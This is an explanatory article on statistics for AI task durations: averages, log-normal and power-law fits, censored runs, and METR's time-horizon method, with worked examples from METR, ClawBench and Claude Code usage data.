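# Summarising AI task durations: single statistics and fitted distributions

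## Task durations and the numbers used to summarise them

The duration of a task is the time from its start to its completion. Researchers who evaluate AI systems use durations to measure difficulty. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, have AI models attempt the same tasks, and report how long a task each model can manage. The best-known figures come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Most tasks are short and a few are very long, so different averages of the same durations can differ widely, and a reader who does not know which average was used can badly misjudge a figure.

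Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's method, give five example tasks:

| Task | Time a skilled person needs |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data from one format to another | 56 minutes |
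| Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, using custom graphics-chip code | 8 hours |

The mean of these durations (their sum divided by their number) is 109 minutes. The median (the middle value when they are put in order) is 9 minutes. The geometric mean (the exponential of the average of their logarithms) is 6.6 minutes. For five values, the geometric mean equals the fifth root of their product.

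Anyone who has to staff or pay for all five tasks needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the total workload of 546 minutes, or about nine hours. Five times the median is only 45 minutes, which is less than the fourth task on the list takes by itself. However, the mean is a poor guide to the length of a typical task, because four of the five tasks are shorter than the mean and the eight-hour task accounts for 88% of the total. The median is a better guide, since half of the other tasks are shorter than it and half are longer.

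The geometric mean averages durations by ratio, so doubling a duration and halving it count as equally large changes. If the eight-hour task took sixteen hours, the mean would rise to 205 minutes, the geometric mean would rise only to 7.5 minutes and the median would not change. If the three-second task took half as long, the mean would fall by less than a second, but the geometric mean would fall to 5.7 minutes. An error of a second or two in the shortest task can therefore change the geometric mean as much as an error of hours in the longest.

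### Human time and run time

Each duration in the table is a single number for the time a skilled person needs to do the task, which METR calls the task length. An AI agent, which is an AI model combined with software that lets it use tools and work in steps, has its own run time, the clock time it spends on the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the organisation's current figures, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. METR does not report exact run times because they vary greatly with the company that hosts the AI model and the agent's set-up.

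In a note on common misreadings of its results, METR describes its headline figure as the amount of serial human labour that an AI model can replace at a given success rate. Because the figure is in minutes or hours, it is easy to confuse with the time the model spends working. A model with a two-hour figure might take twenty minutes or five hours to finish a two-hour task, and its figure would be the same either way.

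METR measures task length in serial work, which differs from total workload even when both are in human hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems add up to a thousand hours of workload, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out and finish within the hour. A long task in METR's sense is one that nobody can easily split, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

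### Why durations are skewed

A duration cannot be negative. A ten-minute job can overrun by hours but cannot finish more than ten minutes early, so durations can spread much further above the middle than below it. Limpert and Stahel (2011) propose a quick check in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*. In a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. If the lower end of that range falls below zero for something that cannot be negative, the normal distribution is the wrong description. The five tasks above fail this check by a wide margin, since their range would run from −308 to 526 minutes.

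The other cause is that delays tend to multiply. An unfamiliar codebase slows each step of a job rather than adding a fixed twenty minutes, and poor documentation slows the same steps further. Suppose a job takes one hour under ordinary conditions, and three independent circumstances are each equally likely to double or halve the time. The job then takes eight hours with probability 1/8, two hours with probability 3/8, half an hour with probability 3/8 and seven and a half minutes with probability 1/8. The geometric mean of these times is still one hour, but the arithmetic mean is 1.95 hours because doubling adds more time than halving saves.

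If a task's duration is the product of many small independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. For this reason, Limpert and Stahel suggest trying the log-normal distribution first for positive data, and they recommend the geometric mean as its natural summary. Their examples come mostly from biology and medicine, however, so the argument only makes the log-normal plausible for task durations.

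### The log-normal distribution

A duration follows a log-normal distribution if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution. The parameter μ, the mean of the logarithms, sets the level, and σ, their standard deviation, sets the spread. Changing the unit from hours to minutes raises μ by ln 60, about 4.1, and leaves σ as it was. In terms of these parameters,

median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

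The first formula holds because half of a normal distribution lies below its centre, and taking exponentials keeps the values in the same order. The average of the logged durations estimates μ, so for log-normal data the geometric mean estimates the median.

The second formula follows from weighting each duration by its length, which means multiplying the normal curve for x = ln(duration) by exp(x). The mean is the area under the resulting curve. That curve is a normal curve of the same width, with its centre moved from μ to μ + σ², multiplied by the constant exp(μ + σ²/2). Since the area under the moved normal curve is one, the mean equals the constant. The moved curve also gives the distribution of hours worked, rather than of tasks, across task lengths.

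In a lognormal distribution with a median of one hour and σ = 1, μ is zero when time is measured in hours, and the mean is exp(0.5), or 1.65 hours. The 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the logarithms, at exp(1.28), or 3.6 hours. Weighting each task by its duration moves that centre up by one standard deviation. The one-hour median is then one standard deviation below the centre, and 84% of a normal distribution lies above that point. Tasks longer than an hour therefore make up half of all tasks but account for 84% of the total hours. The longest tenth of tasks account for 39%.

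How far the averages diverge depends entirely on σ. With the median held at one hour:

| σ | Mean | 90th percentile | Share of hours in tasks above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 hours | 1.9 hours | 69% |
| 1 | 1.65 hours | 3.6 hours | 84% |
| 2 | 7.4 hours | 13 hours | 98% |

The choice between mean and median matters little for most purposes at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 2 an analyst who plans using the median will allow enough time for less than a seventh of the work.

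### How well the log-normal fits

Psychologists have long timed people on short tasks. In a classic study, *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, van der Linden (2006) analysed how long people took to answer questions in an adaptive test from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. His model had a speed parameter for each person and two parameters for each question, one for how much time it takes and one for how well it discriminates between faster and slower people. The log-normal version fitted the response times very well, but a version that assumed normally distributed times could not reproduce their skew.

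For longer work, there is evidence from project management. Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, validated the log-normal for project activities and found that activity times are usually correlated. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) adopts the log-normal for planning building work and computes expected durations with the formula for the mean given above, though adopting a distribution is weaker support than testing it. Kwa and colleagues describe different people's times on METR's own tasks as roughly log-normal.

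"Parkinson" in the title of the 2012 paper refers to a case where the plain log-normal fits badly. Parkinson's law is the saying that work expands to fill the time available. *Research Notes for Appendix A* (Baker and Trietsch, 2010) uses a simpler mechanism, in which people who finish early do not report it. If q is the planned time and Y the true time, the record contains the larger of the two, max{q, Y}. With a planned time of one hour and the log-normal worked through above, half of all records would read exactly one hour, a spike that no log-normal has. The recorded mean would rise from 1.65 to 1.89 hours while the median stayed at one hour, and the variance would fall, so the work would look slower and more predictable than it was. In a more general version, only some early finishes go unreported. The evidence for the mechanism is thin. Baker and Trietsch describe successful checks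 on one set of nine projects and another of five, with the times in the smaller set mostly in whole weeks, and they ask for validation by others.

Studies also disagree about the longest durations. In *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023), delays are log-normal but activity durations follow a power law, in which the probability of a duration d is proportional to d^(−γ). A power law has a heavier upper tail than any log-normal. If γ is 2 or less, its mean is infinite, so the sample average tends to keep rising as data are added, although the median settles. Coarse records make the two distributions hard to distinguish. In *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016), Blenn and Van Mieghem studied the gaps between people's actions online, which are not task durations but pose the same statistical problem. On the news site Digg, the gaps between new followers fitted a log-normal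 better, while the gaps between newly added friends fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.53. When they grouped the follower data by the hour instead of the second, the log-normal began to look like a power law too.

A log-normal is less realistic for very short durations because it allows times arbitrarily close to zero, while any task takes at least as long as it takes to read. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time has little to do with how difficult the work is.

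### METR's task suite and the time horizon

METR built its first task suite from three sources. Kwa and colleagues took 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from one minute to 30 hours. They added seven research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench, each with a nominal length of eight hours. They also wrote 66 single-step "software atomic actions" of one to 30 seconds so that the suite could measure early AI models such as GPT-2. All the tasks have automatic scoring and need much less background knowledge than a typical task in the middle of a larger project.

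The version of the task suite that METR (2026) released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from seconds to about 30 hours. METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 others, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report.

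The spread of durations in this suite results from how METR chose the tasks. METR wanted tasks at every level of difficulty that AI models had reached or might soon reach, but the original suite still had a gap between actions that take a few seconds and most of the HCAST tasks, which take more than four minutes. A mean or median over the whole suite would therefore describe METR's selection and give little information about the work that engineers do. The log-normal argument applies more directly to the times that different people need for the same task.

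METR defines an AI model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

On the way from stopwatch to published trend, METR reduces durations to a single number in three places, and each number feeds into the next:

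- **Per task.** Several people may complete the same task in quite different times, and METR records the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%, by METR's own estimate. The later steps treat the recorded time as exactly known, as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out.
- **Per AI model.** Hundreds of successes and failures on tasks of different lengths become one time horizon. How quickly success falls off on either side of it does not appear in that number.
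- **Over time.** The horizons of successive AI models become one doubling time, the time in which the fitted trend of the horizon doubles. For AI models released since 2023, METR put it at 131 days with the 228-task suite.

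## How a task gets a single human time

To get a single human time for a task, METR pays skilled people to attempt it, times them, drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If it has no valid times, it uses an estimate. How METR treats failures matters more than which average it uses, because counting failed attempts could make the human times for some hard tasks several times longer.

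### Timed attempts

Most of the long timings come from HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and had them work in the same software environment as the AI agents. An attempt counted as a success if it reached the task's target score. METR recorded participants' screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating, and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. For the original suite, METR collected more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. About 250 of the attempts were on tasks that take seconds, so the rest lasted four and a half hours on average.

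METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The bonuses gave people a reason to work quickly, but also to guess or give up early on a task that was going badly and move to one where they expected to earn more. Many of the failures discussed below may come from this incentive.

The other two sources of tasks needed different rules. METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every timing, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. METR staff therefore did the software atomic actions in a purpose-built web application that stopped the timer as soon as they chose a response. Each task had three or four attempts, and 236 of the 249 attempts succeeded.

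For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours per task and measured their scores. The average score of those who worked between seven and nine hours became the threshold that an AI agent has to reach. Every RE-Bench task therefore has the same nominal time of eight hours, however much the tasks differ in difficulty.

All of these times depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues tested this with real issues from one of METR's code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and one fix that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81. AI models performed about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The gap should be smaller on the main task suite, since METR designed those tasks to need little background knowledge. Even so, METR says its human times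 probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their day-to-day job. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

### Why the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher

In a 2026 research note for METR, Barry used tasks with more than one successful attempt to measure how much people's times for the same task differ. In Barry's model, each recorded time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. The logarithm of that factor is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that is the same for every task, so the "true length" is the median time that successful people would take. Barry estimates σ at 0.78.

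Since 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, 80% of single attempts should fall within a factor of exp(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the true length. Barry rounds this to about 3. On a task with a true length of two hours, four out of five successful people would take between 44 minutes and 5.4 hours.

This spread explains the 25% gap between arithmetic and geometric means, which METR reports without a derivation. Suppose n people succeed at a task. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of their n logged times. The difference between any one logged time and that average is normal with mean zero and variance σ²(1 − 1/n). The variance is smaller than σ² because each person's time is also part of the average. By the formula for the mean of a log-normal distribution, one person's time divided by the geometric mean then has the expected value

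exp((σ²/2)(1 − 1/n))

The arithmetic mean divided by the geometric mean is the average of n such ratios, so it has the same expected value. With σ = 0.78:

| Successful attempts | Expected ratio of arithmetic to geometric mean | 80% of geometric means lie within this factor of the true length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 1.36 | 1.0 |

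METR's 25% falls between the values for three and four successes. This matches the data well, since Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful attempts on HCAST tasks, which would average 3.8 for each of the 76 HCAST tasks with timings. Individual tasks can differ from this average. A task with one success has the same arithmetic and geometric mean, and a task whose time was only estimated has neither.

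Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted AI models' performance better than the arithmetic mean did, which they attribute to the times being roughly log-normally distributed. It is also a little less sensitive to chance. With four successful attempts and σ = 0.78, the standard deviation of the geometric mean is 41% of its expected value, compared with 46% for the arithmetic mean. This difference is small, so the choice mostly depends on whether the number should describe the time of a typical successful attempt or the average time across successful attempts. If every task took 25% longer, every time horizon would also be 25% longer, and the doubling time would stay the same.

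### Tasks without valid timings

METR could not get usable timings for some tasks because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. It relied on estimates for 21 of the 169 tasks (12%) in the original suite. In the 228-task suite, the share is 29%, or about 66 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks when it released that suite.

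The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. The five tasks of eight hours or more that have measured times may be the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which were all set at eight hours by definition. The pay limit made it unlikely that anyone would record a much longer success on an HCAST task. If the five are the RE-Bench tasks, METR did not measure the length of any of the longest tasks by timing people to completion.

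For tasks without timings, Kwa and colleagues based their estimates on similar tasks that had them and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone worked through the task to check it but not under the strict conditions of a timed attempt. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one task that nobody completed in a timed attempt. The main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The contributor believes the tester was honest but distrusts the arrangement. METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 hours for the hard version. One of METR's authors replied that they would have liked timings for every task, but that the timings they had already cost more than $150,000.

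Barry measured the error in such estimates on tasks that were estimated first and also had timings from successful attempts. The errors were again roughly log-normal, with σ = 1.05, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of 3.8 of the true length (Barry rounds this to 4). For a task that takes 16 hours, 80% of estimates would fall between about 4 and 61 hours. Since the information in a measurement is inversely proportional to its variance, one estimate gives only about half as much information as one timed attempt (0.78²/1.05² = 0.55).

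The true errors may be larger. Barry could only check estimates for tasks that somebody had completed, while METR mostly uses estimates for tasks that nobody had completed, which are probably harder to judge. A standard deviation also does not measure errors that all go in the same direction.

Kwa and colleagues found that time estimates for the shortest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source software projects, were too low. Annotators had sorted the tasks into ranges of expected time, and METR assigned 3.9 minutes to every task in the shortest range, under 15 minutes. When METR timed people on four of these tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes. On two tasks from the range of one to four hours, to which METR had assigned two hours, people took between two and three hours. Six tasks is a small sample, but a plausible cause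 of the pattern is that the annotators were imagining an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which matters most when the fix itself is short.

OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out by operating a computer, also starts from ranges, one from each of two annotators. The human time is the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator gives one to three hours and the other gives two to six, the midpoints are two and four hours and the recorded time is 2.8 hours. For SWE-bench Verified, METR took the geometric mean of the two ends of a range. For the same two ranges, that method would give 1.7 and 3.5 hours, whose geometric mean is 2.4 hours. The ordinary midpoint is always higher than the geometric one, and the gap grows with the width of the range, so a less certain annotator will tend to make the task look longer.

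A second annotator helps if the two make independent errors. If their errors were as large as those Barry found in METR's estimates, the geometric mean of their two estimates would have a σ of 0.74, slightly lower than that of one timed attempt. A second annotator would not have helped with the short SWE-bench tasks if both had imagined the same well-prepared engineer.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used the 228-task data to test whether an AI agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. The result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

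### What dropping failed attempts does

Suppose someone works on a task for eight hours and then has to stop. The task would have taken that person more than eight hours, but nobody knows how much more. Statisticians call this a censored duration. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses both completed and censored durations. METR instead leaves out failed attempts, and it acknowledges that survival analysis would give longer times for its tasks.

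Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes among 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the main text of their paper, and 286 among about 460 attempts in an appendix on HCAST alone. Depending on the count, 38% to 49% of attempts therefore contributed nothing to the recorded times, mostly because they failed.

The HCAST contributor gives a hypothetical example of how much this can hide. One task takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another takes between 1 and 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. The geometric means are about 4.8 hours and 38 hours. If everyone has to stop after eight hours, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, with a geometric mean of about 4 hours. Only the success rates then differ, at 78% on the first task and 7% on the second, and METR's recorded human time does not include them.

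Kwa and colleagues leave failures out for two reasons. First, to include them, they would have to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent, which would take many more attempts. Second, many people failed for causes that do not apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise, some seemed to get bored or interrupted, and the pay scheme encouraged others to give up early. Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving failures out makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They add that this would make them underestimate what AI models can do.

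The practical reason is weaker if the spread of times is similar across tasks, as Barry's statistical model assumes. With σ fixed at 0.78, only each task's median has to be estimated, and a handful of attempts is enough for that. Each success contributes the height of the log-normal curve at the recorded time, and each censored attempt contributes the area under the curve beyond the time when the person stopped. The best estimate of the median maximises the product of these contributions.

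Suppose that three people complete a task in 2, 3 and 6 hours and two others abandon it. The result depends on the rule and on when the two people stopped:

| Rule | Both stopped after 8 hours | Both stopped after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's rule) | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 3.7 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Geometric mean of the successes, divided by the success rate | 5.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
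| Median of a log-normal fitted to all five attempts, σ = 0.78 | 5.8 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Total hours worked per success | 9.0 hours | 4.3 hours |

When both people stopped after eight hours, survival analysis gives an estimate of the task's length 75% higher than METR's rule does. This result hardly depends on assuming a log-normal distribution, because the five times in order are 2, 3, 6, more than 8 and more than 8 hours, and their median is 6 hours whatever the shape of the distribution.

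When both stopped after one hour, survival analysis adds only about ten minutes, because nearly everyone would still be working on such a task after an hour. Short attempts that end for reasons unrelated to the task therefore change the result very little, so METR's worry about people who quit early to find better-paid work is not a strong argument against this method.

Survival analysis assumes that the people who stopped were no different from those who carried on. Someone who gives up because they are stuck would probably have needed longer than the others, so the fitted median would still be too low. Someone without the right expertise should not have been in the sample, and counting their attempt would make the task look longer than it is for a qualified person. METR's objection is strongest in that last case. It is weaker when a qualified person was still making progress at the eight-hour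 limit, because at least one suitable person then needed more than eight hours. METR could count those attempts as censored and drop only attempts that reviewers judge irrelevant, although reviewers would often have to guess why someone stopped. Barry lists accounting for failed attempts among the reasonable changes not tried in the research note.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimates time horizons on benchmarks built by other groups. To account for human failures, METR divided task times by the human success rate where one was available. The original OSWorld paper reports that people succeeded on 72.36% of its tasks, so METR divided every OSWorld time by 0.7236, which increased it by 38%. On practice papers for the AIME, an American mathematics competition, METR put a strong student's success rate at 0.98 for the first question and 0.10 for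 the last, so the first question's time barely changed and the last one's became ten times longer.

METR describes the adjusted time, which corresponds to the last row of the table, as the expected total human time spent if random people attempt the task one after another until someone succeeds. In the example with eight-hour failures, five people work 27 hours in total and produce three successes, or nine hours per success. Dividing a typical successful time by the success rate gives the same answer only if failed attempts last, on average, as long as that typical time. With the eight-hour failures, it gives 5.5 hours instead of nine.

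METR did not adjust its own tasks in that study, again because many of the failures had causes that do not apply to AI models. It warned that this could make its horizons look short compared with those in other domains. With the overall success rates from the 2025 paper, the same division would have made METR's HCAST tasks roughly 1.6 to 2 times as long on average, and the increase would have been larger for tasks that most people failed.

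### The human time horizon

Failed attempts also make it possible to calculate a time horizon for people. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of success curve they use for AI models to the human attempts, including the failures. They expected a 50% horizon of around eight hours, because they had paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about 1.5 hours.

By this measure, about half of the attempts failed on tasks with a recorded human time of 1.5 hours, even though people could work for more than five times that long. If every failure had been a person running out of time at the limit, the median for such a task would have been about eight hours. If every failure had been unrelated to the task, 1.5 hours would be right. Kwa and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and call the human horizon artificially low, because many failures seemed to result from how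 they paid people. We can't tell from the success rates alone how many failures to discount. Knowing when people stopped would help, because a failure after eight hours is much stronger evidence that a task is long than a failure after a few minutes.

Several AI models have since passed 1.5 hours. METR's January 2026 estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes. The human figure includes people who gave up when another task looked more profitable, so this does not mean GPT-5 outperforms skilled engineers on long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, shows how sensitive such comparisons are to human performance. It measures an AI model's horizon by where its results intersect those of METR's human participants, and by that standard Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with them. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks,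 the same method would put the model's horizon at only 35.9 minutes.

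## What a fitted distribution keeps that a mean or median loses

The previous section's log-normal fit to five human attempts gave only a median, because the example took σ as known. With more data, an analyst can also estimate σ, which measures how much durations vary. Knowing σ matters most in comparisons. Two AI agents with the same median run time can use very different amounts of time overall, and a tool that slows people down on a typical task can still save them hours in total.

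### Fitting with cut-off runs

The method used for the human attempts, called maximum likelihood, multiplies together one contribution from each run and picks the parameter values that make the product largest. A run that finished after time t contributes the density at t:

f(t) = φ((ln t − μ)/σ) / (σt)

A run that the limit stopped at time c contributes the probability of lasting longer than c:

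S(c) = 1 − Φ((ln c − μ)/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. When some runs are censored, no simple formula gives the best μ and σ, so a computer has to search for them.

Suppose an agent makes five runs with a 30-minute limit. Three finish after 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and the limit stops the other two. The finished runs average 11.7 minutes. Counting the stopped runs as 30 minutes each raises the average to 19 minutes, which is still too low because both would have taken longer. A log-normal fitted to the finished runs alone has a median of 10 minutes and σ = 0.57. Under that fit, only 2.6% of runs would last more than 30 minutes, so two out of five would be very unlikely. A log-normal fitted to all five runs, with the stopped runs treated as longer than 30 minutes, has a median of 20.7 minutes and σ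 = 1.06, and 36% of runs would pass the limit. Its mean is 36 minutes, about three times the average of the finished runs.

As with the human attempts, the fit was needed to estimate the mean but hardly needed for the median. The fitted mean was longer than any run in the data. The fit estimates the missing time from the shape of the curve below the limit.

A time limit set in advance applies to every run no matter how much longer the run would have taken, so it avoids the bias that arises when people give up because they are stuck.

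The level μ describes how long a typical run takes. The spread σ describes how much other runs differ from it, which affects how many will miss a deadline. With only these two parameters, the median and one other percentile determine all the other percentiles, so the fit predicts the longest runs from the variation among ordinary ones. A third parameter can describe the tail separately, such as the exponent of a power law for runs beyond some duration, or the share of runs that get stuck and never finish.

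### Run times in ClawBench

In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 153 everyday online tasks, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The models worked on live websites, and the researchers' software blocked the final request so that no order or application went through. Each run had a 30-minute limit. The published durations are run times and include failed runs.

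Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 had nearly equal medians, at 593 and 621 seconds. However, 17.0% of Sonnet's runs hit the limit without passing, compared with 5.2% of Qwen's, or 26 runs against 8. If run times are log-normal, the median and the share at the limit determine σ:

σ = ln(limit/median) / z

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area above it. For Sonnet, this is 1.11/0.95, or 1.16. For Qwen, it is 1.06/1.63, or 0.65. The formula for the log-normal mean then gives the average run time without a limit:

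| | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.9 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Runs at the limit | 17.0% | 5.2% |
| Implied σ | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Implied mean without a limit | 19.5 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Implied mean with the 30-minute limit | 13.2 minutes | 12.3 minutes |

Sonnet has a slightly shorter median duration, but its implied mean without a time limit is 52% longer. Most of that 52% is time beyond the 30-minute limit, which nobody observed. The difference in spread matters mainly to someone who plans to remove the limit.

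The published 90th percentiles allow a check on the log-normal. Sonnet's is no help because it is already at the limit. Four of the AI models have a 90th percentile well below 30 minutes, and for these, the median and the 90th percentile give a σ that predicts how many runs should reach the limit:

| AI model | Median | 90th percentile | σ | Predicted share at the limit | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
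| Qwen 3.5 | 10.4 minutes | 20.6 minutes | 0.54 | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.6 minutes | 17.3 minutes | 0.46 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 0.98 | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.6 minutes | 13.9 minutes | 0.47 | 0.2% | 7.2% |

All four models had more runs at the limit than the log-normal predicts. The excess is about four runs for Qwen and two for Haiku, which could be chance, but Flash Lite had 11 runs at the limit when the log-normal predicts less than one. The recorded shares leave out any run that reached the limit and still passed, so the true excess is at least this large.

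A likely cause is that runs end in very different ways. Zhang and colleagues describe some runs that exit early with almost no actions and others that use up the whole time budget. Of Flash Lite's 153 runs, 131 ended because the agent went idle. In one run, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, repeated an invalid command more than a hundred times until it ran out of time. A log-normal assumes that every run ends eventually, but a run caught in a loop like that might never end without a time limit.

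A third parameter, the share of runs that get stuck, can deal with this. If 7.2% of Flash Lite's runs were stuck and the rest followed a log-normal with a median of 7.4 minutes and σ = 0.34, the distribution would match all three published figures. The match is weak evidence, because three parameters can fit almost any three numbers. Testing the idea would require the individual run times.

If the log-normal describes Sonnet's cut-off runs correctly, doubling the limit to an hour would let nearly two thirds of them finish. If those runs were stuck, doubling the limit would only double the time they waste. Finishing also doesn't mean succeeding, since Sonnet passed 33.3% of the tasks and Qwen 26.1%.

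A median also stops being useful when about half of the runs reach the limit. GLM-5's median was 1,734 seconds, and 48.4% of its runs timed out. The median is so close to the limit that σ is almost impossible to estimate. These figures give a σ of about 0.9, but Zhang and colleagues also report that 69 runs (45%) ended because time ran out, which would give a σ of 0.3.

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, had the same problem with coding agents limited to 200 turns per task. They reported median run lengths because the distribution had a long tail and included capped runs. Where the median run reached 200 turns, they printed a dash instead of a change in run length, because the true median could be anything above the cap.

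### Turn lengths in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in everyday use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

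The median does not show this change, and a log-normal describes it badly. To match a median of 45 seconds and those two extremes, σ would have to rise from 1.13 to 1.32. That would raise the 90th percentile from 3.2 to 4.1 minutes, but Anthropic found that nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed relatively stable. Only the tail lengthened, so describing the change requires a separate tail parameter.

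The choice also affects the estimated total. The rise in σ would increase the mean turn length by 26%. Even doubling the length of the longest 1% of turns would increase the mean by only about 12%, because with σ = 1.13 those turns account for about 12% of the total time.

Turn lengths also depend on who is using the product. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic suggests as one reason for the later fall. New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Treating those turns as censored would probably make the fitted tail too short. In 17% of interruptions, users stopped the agent because it was slow, hanging or doing too much, and those turns would probably have run longer than others.

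### Three averages of the time saved by AI

To find out whether an AI tool saves time, researchers compare how long tasks take with it and without it. They can summarise the comparison in three ways:

- The ratio of means is the mean time with AI divided by the mean time without it.
- The geometric mean ratio is the same calculation with geometric means.
- The mean of ratios divides each task's time with AI by the same task's time without it, and averages the results.

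Suppose AI doubles the time for a one-hour task and halves it for a ten-hour task. The total falls from 11 hours to 7, so the ratio of means is 0.64, a saving of 36%. The geometric mean of the two ratios is √(2 × 0.5), or 1, indicating no change. The mean of the ratios is (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25, an increase of 25%.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proves how the ratio of means, the mean of ratios and the geometric mean ratio are related. The ratio of means weights each task's ratio by its time without AI, so long tasks have the most influence. The mean of ratios is never lower than the geometric mean ratio, and equals it only if AI changes every task's time by the same factor. Lijo is an independent researcher who prepared the preprint with substantial help from an AI model, but these proofs are short and use standard results.

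For log-normal times, the difference between the first two summaries comes entirely from the spread. With A for times with AI and B for times without it, the ratio of means is

exp(μ_A + σ_A²/2) / exp(μ_B + σ_B²/2) = exp(Δμ + Δσ²/2)

where Δμ = μ_A − μ_B and Δσ² = σ_A² − σ_B². The geometric mean ratio is exp(Δμ), which is also the ratio of the medians. If AI leaves σ unchanged, the two summaries agree. If it makes times less variable, the ratio of means is lower.

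A tool could raise the median by 10% because people have to write instructions and check the results, but reduce σ from 1.2 to 0.9 because it prevents the worst delays. With a median of one hour without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 hour | 1.10 hours |
| σ | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 90th percentile | 4.7 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Mean | 2.05 hours | 1.65 hours |

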